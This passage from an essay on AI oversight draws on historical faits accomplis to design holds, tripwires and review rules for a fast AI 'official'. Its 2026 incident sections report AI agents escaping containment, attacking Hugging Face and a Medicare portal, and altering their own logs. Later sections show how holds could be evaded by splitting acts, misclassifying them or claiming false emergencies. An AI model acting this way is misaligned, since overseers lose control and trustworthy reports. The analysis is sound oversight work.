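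The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airports, required 30 days' notice of such a closure and had received none. Daley said he was worried that terrorists might use a small plane to attack the city centre. He also said that any other approach would have been needlessly contentious, though the notice period was meant to give people time to object.

The demolition was visible only during the few hours the machines needed, in the middle of a Sunday night. The regulator's response took three and a half years. The law capped the fine at $1,100 for each day of missing notice, or $33,000 in total. In September 2006 the city agreed to pay that amount and to return $1 million of federal airport money it had spent on the demolition.

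These penalties could hardly have deterred a mayor who wanted a park. Suppose he valued it at $10 million, a modest figure chosen for illustration. With a penalty of $33,000, the act is worthwhile under the earlier section's rule for *p* if the chance of acceptance is above about 0.3 per cent. Adding the $1 million raises the threshold only to about 9 per cent. Congress later increased the maximum fine to $10,000 a day, but even at that rate the fine would have been only $300,000.

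Unlike a burnt archive, the runway could have been repaired, probably within months. But Chicago owned the airport, and the courts ruled that the city could close it. The FAA could punish the city for giving no notice but could not make it rebuild. Notice would have given the airport's supporters a month to sue or negotiate while the runway was still there. They might well have lost, but by acting overnight the mayor forced them to argue for rebuilding the airport instead of keeping it.

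### The removal flights of 15 March 2025

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets an American president detain and remove citizens of a hostile nation during a war or invasion. On 14 March 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation applying it to alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The White House did not publish the proclamation until the following afternoon. Civil liberties lawyers had expected such a move, and they sued on behalf of five detained men very early on Saturday, 15 March. The case, *J.G.G. v. Trump*, went to James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington.

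Boasberg opened a hearing at 5:00 pm to decide whether to protect everyone covered by the proclamation. He asked whether the government planned to remove anyone in the next two days, and its lawyer did not know. At 5:22 Boasberg paused the hearing so the lawyer could find out. Two planes carrying Venezuelans left Texas during the break, at 5:26 and 5:44. The hearing resumed at about 5:55, and at 6:48 Boasberg told the government to bring back any plane in the air. His written order followed at about 7:26. A third plane left ten minutes later, though the government said nobody aboard was being removed under the Act. All three stopped in Honduras and reached El Salvador early on 16 March. They carried more than 260 people, including 137 removed under the Act, whom El Salvador imprisoned.

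The judge's oral order came in time, while the first two planes were still in the air and several hours before the passengers passed into Salvadoran custody, but the planes did not turn back. The government argued that only the written order was binding, that it prohibited removing people but did not mention bringing them back, and that the passengers had already been removed once the planes left American airspace.

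On 7 April 2025 the Supreme Court cancelled Boasberg's order because the men should have brought their cases in Texas, where the government was holding them, but it also said the government had to give people notice and time to challenge their removal. Nine days later Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt for deliberately disobeying him. An appeals court set that ruling aside in August. In November the full appeals court let him restart his inquiry (Cole, 2026, *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials*), and he then ordered a senior Justice Department lawyer to testify.

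In April 2026, a panel of three appeals judges told Judge Boasberg to stop his contempt inquiry into the Trump administration. The majority held that his earlier order was too unclear to support a charge of contempt because it "said nothing about transferring custody", as quoted in Colorado Politics' *Appeals court shuts down Boasberg contempt inquiry into Trump administration* (2026). They also thought he was intruding on decisions about national security and foreign policy. Judge Michelle Childs replied in dissent that courts punish contempt to preserve the law, not out of vanity, as CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights* reports.

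The full court heard the matter on 29 September 2026. Many of its judges seemed sceptical of the government's case, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026), but they did not indicate when they would rule. The government has named Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, as the official who decided to let the flights continue. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*, the government's lawyer told the court that Boasberg should refer her for contempt and move on, and that he had no authority to investigate anyone else. The Venezuelans had already spent four months imprisoned in El Salvador, which no contempt ruling could undo, before El Salvador sent them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange in July 2025.

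The most useful detail for a board may be that both planes left during a break in the hearing, while Boasberg was waiting for the answer to a question. A board could suspend a planned act before asking its official about it. At *s* = 60, a break of 33 minutes would give the official 33 hours. Suspending first is much easier to recommend in hindsight than it was to do that evening, when the judge didn't know that any plane was about to leave and, as the Supreme Court later decided, had the wrong case in front of him. A board can avoid most of these uncertainties by writing its stop order in advance. The order could bind the official as soon as a member speaks it, cover acts already under way, and require the official to bring back anything it has sent.

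### The steel mills in 1952

Courts have sometimes reversed a president's act completely. In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were due to strike at midnight on the 8th, and President Truman feared a shortage of weapons. That evening he announced on television that the government was taking over the mills. Lawyers for two of the companies went to a judge's home the same night.

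The next day a judge refused to intervene, but on 29 April another judge, David Pine, ruled that the seizure was illegal. An appeals court suspended his ruling almost at once. The Supreme Court agreed on 3 May to take the case, heard it nine days later, and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June. He returned the mills that day. The process took 55 days, which is very fast for a constitutional case but eighteen times as long as the city board's 72 hours.

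The court could take 55 days and still reverse the seizure because little changed in the meantime. The companies' presidents kept running the mills, now as managers for the government, and the same workers made the same steel. A pay rise would have been the hardest change to undo, since no company could easily take one back. When the Supreme Court accepted the case, it let the government keep the mills for the time being but prohibited it from changing pay or conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. This kept the seizure from becoming harder to reverse while the judges deliberated.

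Undoing the seizure led to a 53-day strike, which began as soon as Truman gave the mills back. Truman was also unusually helpful to the people overseeing him. He told Congress about the seizure the day after it, invited Congress to overrule him, and obeyed the court even though he thought its ruling was wrong. If he had refused to return the mills, the ruling on 2 June might have been only the start of the dispute.

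### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. When the market opened at 9:30 am on 1 August 2012, a fault in Knight's trading software caused it to send orders that nobody had intended. In about 45 minutes, the firm made some four million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million closing the resulting positions.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that, from 8:01 that morning, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. If they count as the first visible sign, *W* was 89 minutes and *R* was about 134, so the firm was about 45 minutes short. Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but not what it was, and one of their attempts to fix the problem made it worse.

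Most of the trades stood. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled those in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, but the investors on the other side of the remaining trades had traded in good faith and were entitled to rely on the result. Within a week Knight had sold a majority stake to investors for $400 million, and it merged with a rival the following year.

The fault was accidental and unconcealed. It did its damage because each trade was final almost immediately and the next followed within milliseconds, so a manager who took even one minute to decide was far too slow. An emulated official with power to make payments could do similar damage by mistake. But someone who read and understood the emails would have had plenty of time to act in the 89 minutes before the market opened.

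### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The 2026 incidents involve AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. Some of the agents left the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.

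In late May one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents sending each other messages and using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service, and the company opened a security incident the next day. It repaired the service and resumed the tests, but the people leading the repair didn't know about the messages. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

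Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data had been affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. It linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

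If the first visible sign was the overload on 4 July and the point of no return was the start of the main attack on 11 July, *W* was seven days. *R* ran from the same sign to the first stopped tests on 19 July, which is fifteen days, so OpenAI was eight days late. Counting from late May instead adds more than five weeks to both figures but leaves the shortfall at eight days, because *W* − *R* depends only on when the act became final and when the response took effect. An earlier sign helps overseers only if it makes them respond earlier. OpenAI accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a statement also quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

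The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). The Record reported that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or data. Changing the stolen passwords stops further access, but nobody can be sure of making private code secret again once someone has copied it. OpenAI isolated the model that had led the attack and delayed some of its largest training runs.

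The research organisations METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and some 700 of them joined the attack. This is closer to the hundred copies of an official working side by side than to one official running a hundred times faster. The agents also altered records of their own actions. METR and Redwood think they did so to fool the program that marked the tests, not the staff, but the altered records would mislead anyone who read them.

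### The Medicare portal

While investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier runs and found others that had gone wrong. In one, an agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read files that were not public. The intrusion took place between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in Europe and America).

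Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September, by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the email nearly 36 hours later during a daily check and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

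The confirmation came 88 days after the access. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover and record the incident and about 29 days to report it, and Services Australia took five days to read and check the report. If Services Australia had halved that time, the total would have been between 85 and 86 days. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for waiting until September, but according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the agent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

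No overseer could have stopped the act, which took about an hour before dawn. The delay still mattered because the weakness in the portal remained for almost three months, and somebody else could have used it. Even when an act cannot be undone, a quick response may prevent the next one.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | First sign overseers could see | Point of no return | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
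| Mukden, 1931 | Diplomats' reports, mid-September | 22 September, when the cabinet agreed to pay | Decision against expansion, 19 September, with little effect | Japan held Manchuria until 1945 |
| Meigs Field, 2003 | Machines on the runway, late on 30 March | By the next morning | Fine and repayment, agreed September 2006 | The airport became a park |
| Removal flights, 2025 | Lawsuit, early on 15 March | Transfer to Salvadoran custody, early on 16 March | Order to return, 6:48 pm on 15 March, with no effect | Four months in prison; contempt still undecided |
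| Steel mills, 1952 | Truman's broadcast, 8 April | Never reached | Supreme Court ruling, 2 June | Truman returned the mills |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Automatic emails, from 8:01 am | Each trade, from 9:30 am | Trading stopped at about 10:15 am | Loss of over $460 million |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Unauthorised messages, late May | 11 July | OpenAI began stopping tests on 19 July | Copied code; delayed training |
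| Medicare, 2026 | Possibly the portal's own records, 19 June | The same morning | Problem confirmed on 15 September | Exposed files; a government investigation |

Six of these seven cases were chosen because overseers were outrun, so they can't show how often that happens. When a colleague quickly talks an official out of a rash proposal, there is usually nothing to report. The cases also include only incidents that someone discovered. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look, and Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own models in the weeks after that attack.

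Knight Capital is the only one of these cases in which speed was the main reason overseers were outrun. No person can judge orders that arrive every few milliseconds, so only an automatic limit, such as the trading halts that exchanges use, could have worked at that pace once the market was open. In Chicago, the contractors worked at an ordinary pace, and the mayor gained his advantage by preparing in secret and acting on a Sunday night. The Hugging Face attack took three days, but OpenAI took another six to notice that its own agents had done anything unusual.

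Late discovery explains more of the software cases than speed does, and deliberate concealment only partly explains the late discovery. Knight's emails were in its employees' inboxes, one OpenAI team had seen the forbidden messages, and Australia's warning went unread for a day and a half. Overseers might have done better in all three cases with the information they already had, if it had reached someone who understood it and could stop the activity.

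For the human officials, the main obstacle was disputed authority. The cabinet in Tokyo and the court in Washington each decided within a day, but neither decision took effect because the people who had to carry it out denied that it bound them or disagreed about what it required. Chicago's regulator had authority over the notice but not the runway. A faster overseer would probably have achieved little in any of these cases. If Boasberg had ruled at 5:20, before either plane left, he might have kept the passengers in Texas, but there could still have been a dispute over what his order meant.

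The difficulty of reversal was important at Mukden, where the cabinet would have had to confront its own army and much of the public. It also left most of Knight's trades standing. In the steel case, the government and the courts kept reversal easy, and a process that took 55 days succeeded where the much quicker decisions about Manchuria and the removal flights failed. The comparison with the flights is imperfect because a court in Washington can order the return of a steel mill but cannot command the government that holds people in a Salvadoran prison.

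An emulated official could pose together difficulties that mostly arose separately in these cases. It would hold real authority, as the mayor and the Japanese officers did, so an alert designed to detect intruders might not react to it. It would also work at software speed. At *s* = 60, it could spend a subjective month between one evening and the next morning searching its terms of appointment for the sort of gap that lawyers found in Boasberg's order.

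## Delaying acts that cannot be undone

The Supreme Court could take 55 days over the steel mills because it had kept the seizure easy to reverse in the meantime. A city board can make a similar arrangement before it appoints an emulated official, by deciding which acts the official may carry out at once and which must wait. The board should make only a few acts wait, because if everything has to wait, it will soon have more proposals than it can read.

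### Sorting acts by the cost of undoing them

For each kind of act the official could take, the board needs to estimate the reversal cost, how fast that cost rises, and when the act becomes irreversible. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) similarly calls a decision irreversible if the expected cost of reversing it is large, whether that cost is physical, legal, financial or political. By that definition, a payment may be irreversible even though a court could in theory order its return.

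A simple calculation shows why these acts should be delayed. Suppose the board thinks that demolishing an old depot has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting the city by $100,000 and a 40 per cent chance of costing it $80,000, because the building may turn out to be worth keeping. Demolishing it today is worth $60,000 − $32,000 = $28,000. If a three-day survey would settle the question, waiting is worth $60,000, because the city would demolish the depot only if that was the right choice. The city should therefore wait unless the delay would cost more than $32,000. If the city were instead signing a lease with the same chance of the same benefit, and could cancel it for $10,000 before it did any harm, signing today would be worth $60,000 − $4,000 = $56,000. Waiting would gain only $4,000, so the official might as well sign.

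The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher called the value of keeping such a choice open "quasi-option value", as Li explains in *Metis AI* (2026). Li adds that a decision-maker who only maximises expected value, as most AI systems do, will tend to commit too early. A fast official might also commit too early because it is already confident. After 150 subjective days of study, it may be 95 per cent sure that the depot should go, and it would then calculate that waiting gains only $4,000. The board, which has not done that study, would still calculate a gain of $32,000. Both calculations are correct, so the board can't let the official decide which acts need a delay.

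| Act | Cost of undoing it | Point of no return | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a cleaning schedule | Almost nothing | None | Proceed, audit later |
| Renting out a hall in three weeks' time | A $200 refund | The evening of the event | Proceed, audit later |
| Leasing a car park | $40,000, rising by $1,000 an hour | 60 hours | Hold or second signature |
| Making a large payment | Possibly the whole sum | 2 hours | Hold and second signature |
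| Demolishing a building | Impossible to undo | Within 10 hours | Hold and second signature |

Acts that proceed at once must stay easy to reverse until somebody has reviewed them. If staff audit the official's acts once a week, an act may be seven days old when they see it and nearly ten days old when the board's order takes effect. An act that is easy to reverse for only three days therefore needs a hold or a much quicker audit.

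The board can also make acts more reversible, which is often better than delaying them. It can pay suppliers through an account that releases the money after four days, insist on a cheap cancellation clause in every lease, and keep deleted files for a month. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which an AI agent deleted a company's live database despite a declared freeze on changes, but the data survived in a stored copy.

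### A range of acts approved in advance

Ghanem's paper is about AI systems that write, defend and test software, some of which have to act faster than anyone can approve. It proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope", a range of acts that the machine may carry out at full speed, with people auditing a sample afterwards. Every act in the range must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other act needs approval first, and the machine must not take it if there is no time to wait. For example, blocking a suspicious internet address for an hour would fall inside the range because the block expires by itself.

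For the city's official, the range might include any act that costs less than $5,000 and can be cancelled for less than $500 for at least ten days. It also needs a limit on total cost, such as $50,000 a week, because an official at *s* = 60 could otherwise sign many $4,900 contracts before Monday. Only the board should be able to widen the range. Ghanem reserves such changes for people, and Shu and Wei want outside approval before a system can expand its own powers.

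Neither proposal has been tried on anything like an emulated official. Ghanem reports no new experiment and presents the main claims as hypotheses. Shu and Wei offer a theorem that humans keep control if AI has no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct hold on critical resources and little power to expand itself. These conditions already assume most of the conclusion, so the theorem is more useful as a checklist. For example, an official that cannot order a demolition but can approve its own access to the demolition budget meets only some of the conditions.

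### How long a hold should last

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Where an act goes ahead unless somebody objects, the hold must therefore be longer than the response time, *R*. The city board takes 72 hours to respond, so a three-day hold would leave no margin, and one late train could make its objection too late to save the building.

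A hold of 96 hours adds a day's margin and is long enough in an ordinary week, but too short over a long holiday, when the board may need 144 hours. The board could set every hold at a week, or keep the 96 hours and stop the clock while its offices are closed. Stopping the clock causes less delay on ordinary days and removes the official's reason to file proposals just before a holiday. The clock should also start only when a clerk acknowledges the proposal, so that the hold doesn't run while the notice is unread.

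During a 96-hour hold on demolishing a building, an official running at 60 times human speed (*s* = 60) has 240 subjective days to work on the case. It might use them to improve the proposal, or it might move the tenants out and cancel the building's insurance, until refusing the demolition costs more than allowing it. A hold on an act should therefore also cover any preparation that would be expensive to undo.

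A second signature can replace the hold for acts that would be harmful but not disastrous, and supplement it for the worst acts. One engineer who knows the building may respond in an afternoon, while the full board takes three days. But the signature helps only if the engineer notices mistakes that the official missed. Ghanem measures this by comparing how often a checker misses mistakes made by the system it checks with how often it misses mistakes from other sources.

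Suppose one in ten of the official's proposals contains a serious mistake, and the engineer who checks them misses a fifth of serious mistakes, whoever made them. About 2 per cent of proposals would then pass the check with a serious mistake. A copy of the official might miss a fifth of other people's mistakes but four-fifths of the official's, so about 8 per cent would pass with one. These figures are invented, but a copy would have the same memories and habits of thought as the official, so its signature should not count as a second one. A human checker can also lose independence by reading the official's reasons first. The engineer should inspect the plans and write down a view before reading the official's argument, which may be long and persuasive.

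Finally, the official must not be able to carry out a held act alone. An instruction to wait is weak protection if the official holds all the passwords. The bank should refuse large payments without a code that only the board has, and the demolition contract should allow work to start only on the board's written order. The bank and the contractor must be able to check that the code or order came from the board.

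### When proposals outnumber reviewers

These safeguards can all fail if the official proposes too much. Suppose it submits 40 held acts a day and the board can review five. The backlog grows by 35 a day and reaches 350 after ten days, when a new proposal would wait 70 days for review. A 96-hour hold fails much sooner, because the 35 proposals left over from the first day would already take the board a week to review.

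If the board has neither approved a proposal nor objected to it by the time the hold ends, the proposal takes effect under a rule of approval by default and lapses under a rule of refusal by default.

| Rule | Result after ten days | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by default | 50 reviewed, 350 take effect or will do so unread | The hold protects almost nothing |
| Refusal by default | 50 reviewed, 350 lapse or wait | The city loses good proposals |
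| Quota of five a day | 50 submitted and reviewed | The official may bundle many acts into one |
| Most dangerous first | The 50 worst reviewed | Somebody must rank all 400 |

Approval by default also gives the official an incentive to propose harmful acts. If the board reads five of each day's 40 proposals at random and refuses every bad one it reads, a bad proposal still has an 87.5 per cent chance of going through. For an act with a gain of 10 if it goes through and a penalty of 30 if it is caught, any chance above 75 per cent makes the attempt worthwhile. An honest official could also do harm under this rule, since Shu and Wei point out that small risks accumulate as the number of acts grows. If each of the 350 unread proposals independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss is about 30 per cent.

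For acts that the city cannot undo, refusal by default is the only safe rule. It also makes the length of the hold less critical, because if the board is late, the proposal lapses and the building is still there. But a board that lets 350 proposals lapse will come under pressure to approve the next batch in bulk.

A quota relieves much of that pressure. An official at *s* = 60 has time to compare its 40 ideas and submit the best five, so it can use its speed to improve proposals rather than to produce more of them. The quota should be a little below the board's capacity, perhaps four a day, because without slack a single absence creates a backlog that never clears. It should also count reading time, since an official might otherwise combine 60 leases into one proposal as "the property plan for the eastern district".

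Ranking works well only alongside a quota. If the board ranks the proposals by how hard they would be to reverse, it can use its five reviews on the acts where they matter most, and the remaining proposals lapse. The official should not do the ranking, though it could supply the figures for someone else to check.

To help notice the problem early, Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that AI laboratories publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Laboratories would also publish a rule, fixed in advance, for what must be finished before the next step. The researchers use "review debt" for findings that a laboratory carries forward unresolved. They don't claim that any particular ratio between the two times is safe. A city could do the same by publishing the size of its backlog and forbidding the official to build on an unreviewed act. For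 instance, the official could not propose how to spend the proceeds of a warehouse sale until the board had approved the sale.

### Illumina and Grail

Competition authorities have long relied on holds, because it is hard to separate two companies once they have merged their staff and laboratories. The EU Merger Regulation bars companies from completing mergers it covers until the European Commission, the EU's executive, approves them. Lawyers call this the standstill obligation.

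In September 2020 Illumina, an American maker of DNA-sequencing equipment, announced that it would buy Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no revenue, so the purchase fell below the usual thresholds for review. The European Commission invited national authorities to refer it anyway, and France and five other countries did. The Commission accepted the case in April 2021 and, as Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023) explains, this triggered the standstill. On 18 August, four weeks after the Commission began an in-depth investigation, Illumina announced that it had completed the purchase.

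The Commission took 72 days to impose interim measures. These kept Grail separate, stopped the companies from sharing most confidential information and required Illumina to keep Grail viable, according to the chronology in the European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024). Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition, said in the European Commission's *Mergers* (2021) that closing early had put the whole system of advance review at risk. The Commission prohibited the deal in September 2022, and in July 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million and Grail €1,000. In October 2023 it ordered Illumina to dispose of Grail, normally within 12 months, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Unprecedented European Commission Order to Unwind an Acquisition* (2023) reports. The order included what the Commission called "no fait accompli" obligations. Illumina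 spun Grail off on 24 June 2024, 34 months after the purchase, and kept a 14.5 per cent share.

The Commission concluded that Illumina had knowingly broken the standstill. A&O Shearman's *European Commission's record gun-jumping fine on Illumina serves as warning* says that the company had weighed the risk of a fine against a $300 million fee it might owe if the deal collapsed. Willkie's *EU fines DNA sequencing pioneer €432 million* (2023) puts the eventual fine at about $476 million. On those two sums alone, closing early made financial sense if the chance of such a fine was below 63 per cent. The previous record fine was €124.5 million, so a company judging by past cases might have expected to pay less than half the fee. The law allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, but the Commission had never imposed the maximum for this offence.

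On 3 September 2024, however, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal, because the countries that referred it could not have reviewed it under their own laws. The thresholds exist so that companies can easily tell whether a deal needs examination and by whom, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). Three days after the ruling, the Commission withdrew six decisions, including the fine and the order to sell. Illumina (2024) welcomed the ruling and said it no longer had to pay the fine. But Grail had already been independent for ten weeks when the court ruled, and the judgment did not return it to Illumina.

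The European orders may not have been the only reason for the spin-off. The US Federal Trade Commission had also ordered Illumina to sell, and an appeals court had rejected most of the company's challenge, according to the FTC's *Order Dismissing Complaint*.

Illumina could break the standstill because it could close the deal without anyone else's agreement, so the hold depended on its obedience and fear of a fine. The interim measures then kept the two companies apart while the argument went on, which was much of what the hold should have done. The court's ruling also shows that overseers who delay an act without clear authority may themselves cause a loss they cannot reverse. The list of held acts should therefore be clear enough for the official to tell, before acting, whether an act is on it, and the board should settle any doubts about its own powers before the official starts work.

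### Federal rules and arms sales

A required delay is harder to evade when an act has little effect without other people's participation. US federal agencies, for example, must generally publish a new regulation at least 30 days before it takes effect, or 60 days for a major rule. This delay is hard to evade because a regulation does little until companies and courts treat it as binding, and they can check when it takes effect. The delay also helps overseers who take office after the agency acts. On 20 January 2025, President Trump told agencies to consider postponing rules that the previous administration had published but that had not yet taken effect.

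Officials plan around the delay. In May 2008 President Bush's chief of staff told agencies to finish most final rules by 1 November, early enough for even major ones to take effect before the next president's inauguration on 20 January. Agencies can also skip the delay if they have "good cause", but they must give their reasons when they publish the rule, and a court may reject those reasons.

The hold on arms sales is weaker. The president must notify Congress of large sales, generally 30 days in advance, or 15 for NATO members and some other close allies. The sale can then go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution to block it. The president can veto that resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. Congress has never stopped a sale this way, although senior members of the relevant committees can often delay one informally before the formal notice.

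The president can also waive the wait by declaring an emergency. In May 2019 the Trump administration did so for 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8 billion, citing a threat from Iran. Congress voted to block some of them, President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. The State Department's inspector general later found that the declaration had met the law's requirements. But the law doesn't define an emergency, and the inspector general did not judge whether there had been one.

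The Biden administration used the waiver in April 2022 for ammunition for Ukraine and twice in December 2023 for ammunition for Israel. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio used it to speed up about $4 billion in military assistance to Israel. Ukraine was fighting an invasion and needed shells within weeks. Some of the weapons in the 2019 package would take much longer to deliver, and a sale that takes a year to deliver can usually wait 30 days for Congress.

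### How holds fail

The arms-sale law also doesn't require notice to Congress of sales below its thresholds. According to the same inspector general's report, there had been 4,221 of these smaller transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since January 2017. They averaged less than $3 million each, but their estimated total of $11.2 billion exceeded the value of the emergency package. This doesn't prove that anyone split large sales to avoid notifying Congress, since armies buy a lot of spare parts. But a legislature that sees only the large sales may miss more than half the trade.

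An official with a $5,000 limit could use the same gap for salami tactics. A weekly cap helps, and so does applying the limit to the combined value of all acts that involve the same property, supplier or purpose. Random audits catch much of the rest. If staff examine one act in ten and the official splits a forbidden project into 20 pieces, they have about an 88 per cent chance of examining at least one. Recognising that piece as part of a larger project is harder.

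To guard against false emergencies, the board should define emergencies narrowly and have someone other than the official confirm them. It can list the events that count, such as a fire or a wall close to collapse, and let the official take only temporary steps on its own. The official could close the street and move people out at once, but would need a duty officer's agreement to knock the building down. The board should review every emergency afterwards and look more closely at clusters that may not be chance, such as four in the week before an election.

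Wrong classification is harder to notice, because a misclassified act never reaches the people who would have stopped it. An official that describes its own acts may call a 99-year lease routine letting. The board can limit this by using facts that staff can check, such as the sum involved and the last day the act can be cancelled cheaply, and by holding anything that isn't on the list. Honest classifications also go out of date. Changing the format of the city's property records might be trivial in the first year but very costly in the fifth, when the police and the tax office depend on them, so the board should reclassify the acts every year.

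The last failure is routine approval. After several hundred sound proposals, the engineer who gives the second signature will probably stop reading closely. Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that experts as well as novices grow complacent when they supervise reliable automation. Ghanem expects that at high volume, auditing a sample of well-limited acts would catch more errors than approving every act individually, but nobody has tested this directly. Meanwhile, the board can occasionally insert a proposal with a known flaw and count how often the engineer finds it. The flawed proposal must be unable to take effect even if the engineer signs it.

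### What delay costs

A city that pays for a fast official still gains speed when it imposes a hold, though the hold removes much of the benefit for the acts it covers. Acts that are easy to reverse are not delayed. With a 96-hour hold, the warehouse sale takes the official 6.67 days instead of 2.67, which is still about six times faster than a human official. With a week's hold, it would be more than four times faster.

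During the hold, the official can do other work, or the board can pause it so that it cannot use the time to make the act harder to refuse. A pause would also save computing costs if the hardware had another use. But it would interrupt harmless work if the official were also managing 30 other sales, so the board should probably reserve pausing for the few acts where preparation during the hold would do real damage. A legal limit on emulation speed could replace some of these arrangements, but it would slow harmless work as well as dangerous work.

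Outside events continue during the four-day hold, so a buyer may lose patience or a cheap loan may expire. The board can compare the estimated losses with the value of waiting, as in the depot example, and shorten the hold where the losses exceed what waiting is likely to save.

An emergency is the hardest case, because the harm may come before anyone can review the act. Suppose a river is rising at night, and the official wants to open a gate that would flood a business park but save a hospital. If the duty officer can answer in ten minutes, the official's speed gives it ten subjective hours to set out the choice clearly. If ten minutes is too long, the board can decide in advance at what water level the gate should open, and connect the gate to a gauge that the official does not control. There will still be emergencies that nobody foresaw. A board that forbids irreversible acts in those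 cases accepts the risk of losing something the official could have saved, and it should tell the city so before it makes the appointment.

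## Responding to acts already taken, and rehearsing the response

A hold protects only against the acts on its list. An official may describe a demolition as repairs, or take a harmful action that nobody thought to list, and its overseers must then respond to an act already under way. The city board needs 72 hours to respond, so it needs a way to respond to the worst acts without meeting first.

### Deciding the response beforehand

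With a tripwire, overseers deliberate before the act instead of after it. Suppose the board resolves in January that if the official commits more than $50,000 in a week, the bank will stop paying on the official's new contracts. When the official exceeds the limit in June, nobody has to convene or decide, which saves 36 hours. Staff need only the total, so they can skip the 18 hours it would take to understand the contracts. But if a clerk must still read the log and pass the order to the bank, *R* is 6 + 12 = 18 hours, which is too long to stop the two-hour payment or the ten-hour demolition. The board therefore also has to arrange in advance how the breach will be detected and the order carried out. If the bank's software keeps the running total and refuses the contract that would take it over the limit, *R* falls to about a minute.

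The automatic response should be easy to undo, because nobody has yet judged whether the act was harmful. A freeze keeps the situation much as it was while the board takes its usual 72 hours. Acting early also seems to help states. In a 2022 interview, Colas cites Altman's research and says that a vigorous military response during a land grab is often enough to make it fail.

A reliable freeze also reduces the official's incentive to attempt a fait accompli. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75 per cent. If the freeze catches nine attempts in ten, that chance is at most 10 per cent, and the expected value of an attempt is at most 1 − 27 = −26.

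### The dispute over military tripwires

In military use, a tripwire is a force too small to stop an attack, but whose soldiers' deaths are supposed to bring a larger force into the war. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous in 1966 with the example of West Berlin, where some 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, were stationed deep inside communist territory and could not have held the city. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and he thought the United States would then have to respond.

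Altman, citing West Berlin as a precedent, says tripwires are often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis, but he doubts that an ally's troops are always enough or that American troops are always worth the risk. A U.S. Naval Institute essay proposes stationing an American brigade in Taipei, for a reason that overseers will recognise. The brigade would force China to decide whether to start a full-scale war, when it could otherwise invade Taiwan first and leave the United States to decide how to react. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, attributes the deterrent effect to nationalism, which lets even a small force tie the defender's hands.

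However, the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that soldiers' deaths need not force a government to respond. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers after losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. Even an attacker that expects a response may hope to finish before reinforcements arrive, then hold a position that the defender could retake only with unacceptable losses.

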